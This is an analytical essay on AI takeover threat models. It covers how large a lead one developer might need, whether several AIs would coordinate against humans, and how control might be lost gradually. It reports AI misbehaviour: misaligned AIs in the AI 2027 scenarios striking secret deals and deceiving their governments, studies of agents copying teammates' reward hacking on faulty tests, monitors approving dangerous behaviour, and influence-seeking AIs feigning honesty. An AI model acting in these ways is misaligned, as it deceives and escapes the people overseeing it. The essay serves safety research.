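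He still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in a gradual takeoff, and that leads of this size are fairly common. He lists things that might lengthen a lead, including the leader's appeal to investors and talented staff, the data it collects from its users, and lobbying for rules that make it harder for others to enter the market. He thinks it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years. But he told a commenter that the corrected argument points to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion. It becomes harder for anyone to stay far enough ahead as AI research spreads more widely. He was also surprised to learn that Christiano had never objected to the idea that a major power, as opposed to a company, might pull far enough ahead to win a war.

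The correction may go too far. A commenter asked whether the ability to take over the world should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", admitting that his model was rough. In Bostrom's equation, a rival that starts three months behind stays three months behind, yet the leader goes from being 1.1 times as capable as the rival to more than 120 times. If a conflict broke out at that point, the gap in capability would matter more than the gap in time. The correction weakens Kokotajlo's original argument most where most discoveries are public and everyone speeds up together, and least where the leader's progress comes mainly from its own unpublished work.

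### The leads in late 2026

Test scores can now be compared with these thresholds. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability into an Intelligence Index. When it introduced the current version on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second with 57. One day later, Google took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The next day, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which came third with 61 points (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

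First place changed hands twice in three weeks, and which model ranks first also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, but describes it as bad at software engineering.

Developers can also catch up quickly. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, after more than seven months without a new large commercial model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives it 53 points on the index then in use, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model.

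The best evidence on leads measured in time comes from comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of ability, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, which could matter a great deal in a takeover, Barry reports a longer lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

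The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. Gemini 4 Argon, which had tied with GPT-6 Astra on the old index, was 7 points behind it on the new one.

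These lags can be set against Kokotajlo's threshold by asking how much faster than in the industrial era progress would have to be for each one to count as a 30-year lead:

| Models compared with the best closed ones | Lag | Speed-up needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days | 118 times | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, average for 2026 | 4 months | 90 times | Epoch AI |
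| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days | 62 times | Raschka |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | 51 to 60 times | Barry |
| Open models on private tests | 8 to 10 months | 36 to 45 times | *How far behind are open models?* |

Kokotajlo assumed that progress would speed up 10 to 100 times. At 100 times, every lag in the table except the first would be long enough, but at 30 times none would be. A front-runner would first have to beat the other closed developers, though, and their public models are much closer to the top than any open-weight model. A one-month lead over the nearest competitor would be long enough only if progress were 360 times as fast as in the industrial era. On the public evidence, no developer is close to a decisive advantage over its rivals, unless a takeoff like the one Bostrom describes magnifies a lead of weeks.

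Kokotajlo's scenario for a gradual takeoff has the same difficulty. The best project starts a year ahead of the next, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months partway through. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and it would reach his threshold of 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

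### Unreleased models and the pace of progress

The public scores leave out models that developers have not released. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The real gap could be larger or smaller than it looks, because both the leader and the laggard may have unreleased models. For example, Google returned suddenly in September but had probably made its seven months of progress gradually, so the public rankings had presumably made it look further behind than it was.

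Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on matters such as test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

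This looks like an early form of the process behind Bostrom's crossover, in which the system's contribution to its own improvement outgrows everyone else's. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, the estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

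Faster progress at one company gives it a longer lead only if its rivals do not speed up as much. Suppose two developers start level, and one then works at twice the old pace for a year. If the other stays at the old pace, it will need another year to reach the point the first has reached. If it works at one and a half times the old pace, it will need another four months, and if it also doubles its pace, there is no gap. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so we cannot use it to determine which of these cases we are in. It also compares the pace with recent AI progress, not with the Industrial Revolution, so a doubling does not put the world at any particular point on Kokotajlo's scale.

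The assessment does offer some support for his picture of hoarding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that it knows things its competitors do not, and that secrecy protects its position. Outsiders cannot work out from what METR was able to publish how many months of lead those secrets give Anthropic.

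Even a complete set of scores would not measure power. The Intelligence Index tests how well a model answers questions and completes tasks. It doesn't measure how many copies the developer can run, how much money and hardware it has, or whether its systems have access to anything that would matter in a conflict. If two models were almost equally able but one developer could run ten times as many copies, that developer might well be stronger even if its model had the lower score.

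## Would other AIs side with humans or with each other?

With no AI far enough ahead to defeat both humanity and all the other AIs, a takeover in the near future would probably require several AI systems to act together, or most of them to stand aside. People who speak of "the AIs" as one side assume they would act together.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known argument of this kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He supposes that people keep building AIs that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity. He argues that the AIs would win because there would be so many of them, even if they weren't superintelligent and each could do only roughly what a skilled person can do working remotely from a computer.

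The number comes from the gap between the cost of creating an AI and the cost of running it. Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing advanced AI might need. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

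Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to create the AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of personnel in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. His figures are for an AI that arrives fairly soon, around 2036, and he says a later arrival would mean more copies.

Running costs have since made the number look less certain. Many recent models reason at length before answering, which can take far more computing than a quick reply. When OpenAI's o3 model first appeared, its most thorough setting cost around $3,000 a task, and one critic argued that such prices made Karnofsky's scenario much less plausible. If a task is a day's work, a company with $10 billion could buy about 13,000 worker-years at that price, too few to outnumber humans, but 13 million at $3 a task. Prices have fallen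 a long way since o3, so the objection is now much weaker, but the number of copies still depends heavily on price.

Another reader checked the count a different way. As a rule of thumb, the money needed to train a language model would also pay for it to write about as much text as it was trained on, give or take a factor of ten. If the model was trained on 20 trillion words, and a worker thinks at 100 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, that money would buy about 1.7 million worker-years, less than a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure.

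Neither calculation refutes him, because the first copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it. He thinks their numbers could quickly reach billions. But growth would take longer from a smaller start, and in the meantime people might notice the danger and rival developers would be building AI populations of their own.

Karnofsky considers the objection that if many companies and governments have AI, there should be a balance of power in which nobody can bring down civilisation. He replies that this doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them, because the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans would then matter most. The reply is correct if that condition holds, but his critics dispute the condition. Cold Takes offers little argument that the AIs would coordinate.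 It notes that they would have many ways to do so, such as emailing each other, and leaves the question of why they might attack for later essays.

In the share-of-strength model, rebel AIs' chance of beating humans depends heavily on whether other AIs side with the humans. If the AIs have a combined strength of 16 and humans have a strength of 1, the AIs win 94% of the time when all of them rebel. If only half of them rebel, the rebels win 89% of the time when the other half do nothing, but 47% when the other half fight for the humans.

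Karnofsky has used the same argument from numbers to describe a good outcome. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he imagines a world where safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people outnumber criminals today. So by his argument, the advantage goes to whichever side most of the AIs join.

One reader of the original essay doubted that AIs could trust one another enough to plan a revolt. If they arranged it by email, a human overseer could pose as an AI and ask about the plans. More generally, the reader argued, anything that helps AIs trust each other, such as a way to inspect each other's inner workings, would also help people check them. This is a good objection as long as people, or AIs loyal to them, can use the same tools. It fails if the AIs become so complex that only other untrustworthy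 AIs can understand them.

### Merging and bargaining over values

Barnett thinks a violent takeover by a united group of AIs is unlikely, and has responded to several arguments that AIs would unite. One argument is that advanced AIs could merge. Two AIs with different goals would jointly build a successor that pursued both goals, weighted by what each AI contributed, and then give it their resources. They would not have to trust each other afterwards if both could check the successor's design.

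Barnett replies that today's AIs cannot do this and that their ability to coordinate will improve by degrees. Power would then concentrate gradually, and people would see the harm before it became extreme and could pull back. He also expects humans to hand over control of the world while AIs are only modestly better than people at coordinating. If perfect coordination comes later, he thinks our smarter descendants can deal with it.

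One reader of Barnett's pointed out that engineers already merge AI models by combining their parameters, but Barnett meant a merger of goals. A more serious objection was that we can infer little about future AIs from the limits of current ones. Another reader doubted that people would pull back in time, since they have known about the harms of climate change and ransomware for years and have not stopped either. Barnett is probably right that coordination will improve gradually, but his conclusion also depends on governments and companies acting on the warning, and they have a poor record of doing so.

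Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, makes a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, they would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. They could make agreements by reasoning about each other's code, which humans could not do reliably enough to take part. He thinks this would defeat any plan to keep AIs in check by setting them against each other.

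Yudkowsky may well be right that unaided humans could not verify such an agreement. But if one of the twenty AIs really worked for humans, it could read the code and negotiate for them, so his conclusion holds only if none of the twenty really works for humans. The AIs would also need access to each other's code. Developers guard their models from competitors and can inspect their own freely, so at first an AI's owner could examine it far more easily than a rival AI could.

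AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, includes a bargain of the kind Yudkowsky fears. In the ending where the arms race continues, the misaligned American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other, while their governments believe the AIs have helped them negotiate peace. The AIs design a joint successor called Consensus-1, which both governments accept as the guardian of the peace treaty. It inherits its makers' distorted values and later kills almost everyone.

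A sequel, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), turns out differently because one of the AIs is loyal. Agent-4, a misaligned American AI, lets Chinese hackers steal it. The leading Chinese AI, also misaligned, studies the stolen copy and decides to cooperate. To make sure that neither side cheats, they form a joint entity from hundreds of thousands of copies of both. But the United States has another AI, Elara-3, which is loyal to the people it works for and has more computing power. The two misaligned AIs estimate that they have only a 10% chance of a successful takeover, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. The Chinese AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while the other two hide the division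 of space from their own governments.

Humanity gets a share here because an AI represents it in the negotiations, but the share is small. Elara-3's side would probably have won a war, but Elara-3 cares about the deaths it would cause and would rather have a quarter of space for certain than risk losing everything. The allies give up a 10% chance of victory and get three-quarters of space. Kokotajlo commented that he had not previously thought carefully about whether two different misaligned AIs would cooperate in this situation. Neither scenario is evidence of what real AIs would do, but the second shows that a human negotiator with a loyal AI could still lose most of what is at stake to opponents who care less about bloodshed.

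### Copies, and agents that reason alike

Copies of one model look like the most natural allies. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which, in September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to the labour of 15 million people. Employees have begun to say "Agent-4 thinks" when they mean the whole collective. The individual copies do not mind being shut down, which happens all the time, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, much as a company does.

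Barnett has two objections. The first is that competing developers train their models separately, and later adaptation creates differences even between copies of one model. The second is that it is unclear why copies would care about the same things. Each might want resources for itself, which would make the copies rivals.

In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that copies need not share a goal, and compares selfish copies to clones of a psychopathic egoist. Such clones would all be dangerous for the same reason without being on the same side. But he thinks the alignment of copies is highly correlated, so if one is untrustworthy, the others probably are too. He thinks some of this correlation may extend to successive generations of a model and to models that different companies train by similar methods.

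One of Barnett's readers argued that there will be little variety among AIs, because the best model is a natural monopoly and customers have no reason to pay for any other. That had not happened by late 2026, when several developers were repeatedly overtaking one another. But there are still only a few leading models, each running in many copies, so a flaw in one could affect a large part of the world's AI, though not all of it.

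Copies might also be able to cooperate without communicating. Some theorists expect advanced AIs to follow logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons the same way. Two copies facing the same decision could then each cooperate, knowing that the other would reach the same conclusion.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that an AI values a successful revolt at 10, a failed one at −20, and carrying on with its work at 3. If *p* is the chance that enough others join, revolt is the better choice only when:

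10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 3

This requires *p* to be above 77%. Suppose the revolt needs five other AIs, each of which has a 90% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the AI stays at work. If the five are copies that will all make the same choice, the chance is 90%, so the AI revolts. The two cases differ only in the correlation between the five AIs' choices. The same correlation protects humans if the copies are loyal, because they will all refuse.

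Barnett answers that coordination is difficult because communication and effort must be synchronised without waste, not because of decision theory. This is why large organisations often become less efficient as they grow. The example leaves this problem out, since it assumes that all six AIs know the plan and when to begin. Barnett's reply applies strongly to a long campaign that requires many different jobs, but less to something simple that each copy could do separately, such as failing to report what another copy has done.

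### Shared grievances

AIs with different goals might still share a reason to revolt if the law lets people own them, shut them down and replace them. Barnett proposes to remove this motive by giving AIs legal rights and a place in existing institutions. He expects people to do something like this, partly out of self-interest.

The best rejoinder is that a misaligned AI with a large advantage might have to act faster than a peaceful transfer of power usually allows. It might expect to lose its advantage soon, either because people were making rapid progress in controlling AI or because a newer model was about to replace it. Suppose AIs had the right to own property but not to vote, and came to own more than 95% of all capital within a few years. Governments would be tempted to tax or confiscate it, and the AIs would know this. Giving them political power as well would mean abandoning one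 person, one vote. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem and thought it a much better argument than the others for a sudden, violent takeover.

Another reader objected that granting rights to beings so much more capable than their fellow citizens means giving up control. This may overstate the problem, because a right not to be deleted gives an AI much less power than a right to own armies. But rights only remove a motive for joining a revolt, without giving an AI a reason to risk anything in defence of humans. In the example with a strength of 16, that made the difference between 89% and 47%.

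### What a story about coordination has to explain

Carlsmith argues that anyone who predicts a takeover by several AIs working together has more to explain than someone who predicts a takeover by one. They have to explain why all the relevant AIs are misaligned, why they can coordinate, why coordinating is in their interest, and why they choose this partnership over others open to them, including one with humans.

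Several AIs could be misaligned by coincidence or because of a common cause. Suppose four leading developers each have a 70% chance of producing a misaligned AI. If the chances are independent, the probability that all four AIs are misaligned is 24%. If a single flaw shared by all the developers' training methods determines the outcome, the probability is 70%. AI Futures Project notes that a closer race between more companies brings a wider variety of powerful AIs, making it more likely that at least one is aligned and also more likely that at least one is misaligned. In the example with independent chances, these probabilities are 76% and 99%, so humanity would usually have both an enemy and a potential ally.

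How well AIs can coordinate depends on their setting as well as on the AIs themselves. People can monitor or limit the messages AIs send each other. But AIs can also cooperate without communicating, by correctly guessing what others will do. In Carlsmith's example, an AI assigned to watch another for signs of power-seeking approves behaviour it recognises as dangerous, though the two may never have exchanged a message.

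If three AIs with different goals take over the world together, each can expect only part of what it would have gained by taking over alone, and each has to worry that the others will turn on it later. This makes a joint takeover less attractive compared with continuing to work for humans, though how an AI would weigh conquest against peaceful gains is a large, separate question.

The choice of partners gets the least attention in most takeover stories. Carlsmith asks why a large group of people doesn't band together to rob a man called Bob. Morality and the law are part of the answer, but the group would also have to organise, each share would be small, and there is no particular reason to choose Bob. Talk of "the AIs" against "the humans" treats humanity as the obvious target, but an AI looking for allies might equally join one group of humans and AIs against another.

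Humans would have something to offer as partners because they already own the land, factories and power stations, and they might ask for little in return. Karnofsky points out in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that letting people live well on Earth could take a tiny fraction of the resources of an AI with ambitions in space. But one of Barnett's readers observed that humans remain an indirect threat as long as they can build new AIs with different goals. A misaligned AI might therefore insist on controlling what people build next, which most people would regard as having already lost control.

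These conditions are less demanding than they look when listed separately, because a single cause can satisfy several at once. If every leading model came from similar training and ended up with the same unwanted goal, the AIs would all be misaligned, could predict each other easily, and would have no need to divide the winnings. Carlsmith also describes how an alliance could form without preparation. One AI rebels openly, and others join because they expect it to win and want a share, or because they fear its defeat would leave them worse off. The first few AIs' decisions would then matter a great deal to the rest.

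### Do AIs favour one another?

Experiments have begun to test parts of this, including whether models prefer the work of other models. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected 109 product advertisements, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by humans. Five language models each wrote their own version of every text, then chose between human and AI versions, for instance by recommending one of two products. The models saw each pair in both orders, because many models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Human research assistants made the same kind of choice for texts by two of the five models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing who had written them.

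| Text | AI version chosen by models | AI version chosen by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Products, by GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts, by GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries, by GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, by GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts, by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film summaries, by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The models chose the AI version more often than people did in every case except the last. The gap for products is very large and hard to explain by better writing, since most of the human judges preferred the human text. But there were only 13 judges, with six for each kind of text, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary.

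The models were never told who had written each text. Yu (2025) argues in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that their preference for AI-written text may therefore have less to do with recognising an AI author than the comparison with discrimination suggests. Laurito and colleagues did not test whether the models recognised AI authorship, and they attribute part of the effect to style.

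If models were loyal to their own kind in any stronger sense, one might expect each to favour its own writing most. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices from the experiment. After adjusting for the general appeal of each writer's text and each judge's general liking for AI text, it found that models favoured their own texts by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which is not distinguishable from zero. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which come from the same company, showed no sign of favouring each other either. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an extra preference of five points, but it could have missed one of two or three.

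In a hiring study, by contrast, models that screened job applications preferred résumés they had written themselves to those written by people or other models, even when the content was equally good, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). The bias against human résumés ranged from 68% to 88% across the models. The two results may differ because the tasks do, and Żatuchin describes the wider research on self-preference as finding a real but small and uneven effect. The hiring result is mixed evidence on alliances, because a model that marks down every other author's work is biased against rival AIs as well as people.

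A shared taste in prose can still do harm. If AIs come to make many of the world's purchasing and hiring decisions, people who write without AI help could lose out everywhere at once, even if no AI planned it. But the models' shared taste does not show that they would seize power together, because choosing an advertisement required no sacrifice from them and gave them no chance to help another AI by harming a human.

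### Does misbehaviour spread between AIs?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to Carlsmith's picture of a revolt that others join. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Honest code would fail that test, and the instructions forbade the only way of passing it. An agent could therefore follow the rule and fail, report the fault, or cheat.

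Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents of the same model into teams that shared a record of everyone's work. When agents saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat and the record showed the rejections, 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat also cheated.

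Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each that always cheated. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

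This is good evidence that one agent's behaviour can change that of many others, and that testing agents one at a time can miss this effect. It is also a reason to doubt that many AI monitors will make independent mistakes. If ten monitors each had a 7% chance of misbehaving, the chance that all ten would misbehave together would be negligible if they were independent, but far higher if they all copied the first.

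But the agents were not pursuing a common cause. Vaid suggests that they took the record as permission to cheat and learned from it how to do so, and several results support this. Agents working alone, with no teammate to imitate, cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat, attaching a teammate's name to it made no difference. Cheating also raised an agent's score on its assigned task, whereas an AI that joined a revolt would be abandoning its task and risking shutdown.

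The habit of cheating did not last long either. Agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen a cheat accepted, and 32% of the time if they had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. A group with a lasting shared aim would have kept pursuing it on the next problem.

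Honest agents also had influence. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating in the networks reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Timing mattered too. In a separate experiment with teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning if the record showed that the system had already accepted it. If AIs respond to a revolt in anything like this way, a loyal AI that speaks up early could be much more useful than one that waits until the rebels appear to be winning.

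Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. A conspiracy that included both kinds of model would have had a member that reported it. But the ranking may not be stable, because other researchers found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Nobody can yet predict which models would defect from a conspiracy.

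## Can humans lose control if no single AI has the advantage?

Humans could lose control even if the AIs do not unite and none of them gets far enough ahead to defeat the rest. No AI would then have a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, but a balance of power among the strongest parties does not by itself protect weaker ones. The great powers of the early twentieth century held one another in check while they ruled most of Africa and much of Asia.

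The main argument for measuring AI's advantage against humans is that humans could lose control even if no single AI can beat all its rivals. People who worry about a takeover mostly want to know whether humans will go on deciding their own future. Humans could lose that power to one AI, to a hundred AIs that distrust one another, or to companies and governments that no longer need them. Anyone who looks only for an AI with an advantage over all the others will miss the last two dangers.

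### Global vulnerability

Carlsmith uses a broader term, global vulnerability, for a state in which humanity stays in charge only because people succeed in restricting what AIs can do, because the AIs choose not to seek power, or because of some mix of the two. The AIs' chance of taking over need not be high, only more than trivial. A single AI with a decisive strategic advantage is an extreme case of global vulnerability.

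A vulnerability is local if the worst outcome falls well short of a takeover. For example, an AI might be able to manipulate its training to protect its goals but not to escape from its developer. People can find and correct a local failure, but they might not get the chance after a global one, which is why some writers say that humanity must get AI alignment right "on the first critical try". Carlsmith adds that people will probably survive a takeover attempt that has a low chance of success, and can learn from it.

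Humans can be vulnerable to an AI attack that never comes. Carlsmith compares this to running an experiment next to a supervolcano. It is essential that the volcano doesn't erupt, but it may not have been going to erupt anyway. Similarly, an AI with a 1% chance of seizing the world through lies and murder might have no interest in trying.

Carlsmith classifies vulnerabilities by how likely power-seeking is to succeed and how many AIs it takes. Power-seeking is easy if it would very probably succeed, and non-easy if it has a real chance but could well fail. It is unilateral if one AI is enough and multilateral if it takes several, which may coordinate or act independently. The classic scenario, in which a superintelligent machine with no peers overpowers everyone, is an easy, unilateral takeover. The table compares it with an example of each other type. The example of the two rival companies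 is Carlsmith's, and the rest are illustrations.

| | Easy | Non-easy |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | A superintelligent AI with no peers defeats everyone. | An AI escapes from its developer and has a one-in-ten chance of taking over before people find it. |
| Multilateral, coordinated | A company uses its older AIs to contain a superintelligent one. They let it out, and nobody else can stop it. | AIs at two companies agree to seize the power grid and the telephone network, but loyal AIs elsewhere might defeat them. |
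| Multilateral, uncoordinated | The AIs that run the world's armies all stop taking orders in the same week, each for its own reasons. | One company's AI goes rogue. People ask a rival company's AI for help, but it goes rogue too, without any contact between them. |

If AIs don't coordinate, something else has to explain why they would go rogue at about the same time. Suppose that two AIs will each go rogue once, at a random moment in the next ten years, and that people lose control only if the second does so before they have dealt with the first. If dealing with the first takes a month, the chance of losing control is 1.7%. If it takes a year, the chance is 19%. Dealing with a rogue AI quickly would therefore give a lot of protection if the moments were random. They might not be, because a war or a natural disaster could give many AIs an opportunity at once.

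Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid building a single AI with a decisive advantage, but only with the help of other powerful AIs to secure computer networks, test defences and watch for suspicious behaviour. People who rely on those AIs would be vulnerable to them. He therefore expects multilateral vulnerability to be much harder to avoid, and he thinks AI development will lead to global vulnerability of some kind by default.

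He also mentions some ways to reduce this dependence. Searching computer code for hidden back doors takes skill but little long-term planning, so an AI with no long-term goals might do it. People could also use ordinary tools whose workings they can check, and in some fields a weaker defender may be able to hold off a stronger attacker. Nobody has shown that these measures would be enough against superintelligent AIs. But global vulnerability is a broad category, and a world can stay in it for a long time. By a similar standard, humanity has been vulnerable for decades to the governments that own nuclear weapons, and has survived because those governments have chosen not to use the weapons and because other governments restrain them.

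### One AI or many?

Whether a takeover is unilateral depends on how one counts AIs. A developer can run many copies of the same model at once, and Carlsmith counts each copy as a separate AI. He used to count copies as one agent if they had a common lineage and worked towards the same outcome, and he included updated versions and successors that kept the goal. He did not include AIs from different companies that happened to have the same goal, or copies that each sought power for itself.

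The rule matters for cases like the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in the AI 2027 scenario. Under Carlsmith's old rule, the copies are one agent, so if they took over by themselves, the takeover would be unilateral. Under his new rule, it would be a coordinated takeover by 300,000 AIs, and anyone who predicted it would have to explain how the copies could coordinate and why they would want to. Two forecasters who gave very different probabilities for a unilateral takeover might therefore disagree only about how to count the copies.

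Carlsmith admits that the new rule has odd results. A single chatbot reply may involve several copies of the model, but it is natural to think of the chatbot as one AI. He is also inclined to make an exception for a copy that escapes and makes further copies of itself, which then take over together. He would call such a takeover unilateral because the loss of control began with one AI.

When comparing strength, it is better to ask whether the copies act on one plan, since Agent-4's copies would fight as one side whether we counted them as one AI or many. Counting every copy separately is useful for preventing a takeover, because it reminds people that copies may need to communicate and that their messages can be monitored or blocked.

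### Destruction without domination

AIs that could not take over the world might still be able to do catastrophic damage to it. AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala calls this ability a "major strategic advantage" and sets the threshold at a risk of serious worldwide harm to people's well-being, with at least ten million deaths.

Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths is about one in every 800 people alive today. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed several times as many, with no intelligence behind it. An AI could therefore reach the threshold while remaining very far from world domination.

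An AI would need less capability to cause destruction than to dominate, since it wouldn't have to rule or even survive afterwards. One outstanding ability may be enough. Sotala focuses on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and notes that an AI could be dangerous in one of these fields without being superintelligent in general. How much ability it needs depends on the world's defences. A new virus would kill fewer people if health systems could detect it early and produce a vaccine quickly, so better public health would reduce the danger from AI as well as from natural outbreaks.

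A balance of power gives much less protection against destruction than against domination. Each additional rival makes it harder for any one AI to rule the world, but may also be one more AI that can cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten AIs each have a major strategic advantage, and each has an independent 2% chance of using it in the next decade. The chance that at least one does is 18%, compared with 2% if there were only one such AI. The extra AIs make people safer only if they prevent enough attacks to offset this added risk.

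Most of humanity would survive a catastrophe at Sotala's threshold, but the catastrophe could make a takeover easier. Sotala suggests that it might contribute to global turbulence, a period when institutions are strained and people find it harder to cooperate and plan ahead. Another AI that went out of control during such a period could do much more damage than in calmer times.

### Losing control without an attack

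Power can also pass to AIs without any attack. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* lists four ways AIs might gain a decisive advantage over humans. Three involve a sudden jump in ability: an AI might learn to use computing power that already exists, design faster hardware for itself, or design a more intelligent successor. In the fourth, businesses and governments automate their work to save money and improve quality, and keep giving their AIs more to do until the AIs run large parts of society. An AI that gained power gradually might still make a sudden jump later.

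*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) explains more fully how a gradual shift could go wrong. Christiano expects failure to come from two problems with the way developers train AIs. He thinks it will probably not come from a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

One problem is that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it helps far more with goals that are easy to measure. Police forces would get better at reducing complaints and reported crime, partly by hiding failures, and companies would get better at making profits, partly by manipulating their customers. Investors would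 still own shares and try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded.

For a while, people would notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually society would become too complex for them to understand, and they would have to leave the corrections to AIs, which would again pursue something measurable. People might be getting richer throughout, and they might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

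The other problem is that training might produce AIs that seek influence. Developers keep the versions of a model that perform well, and an influence-seeking AI would perform well so that people trust it with more responsibility. Testing may not help much, because rewarding AIs for seeming honest also rewards those that only pretend to be. Christiano does not know how common such AIs would be, but he finds it very plausible that they would appear by default.

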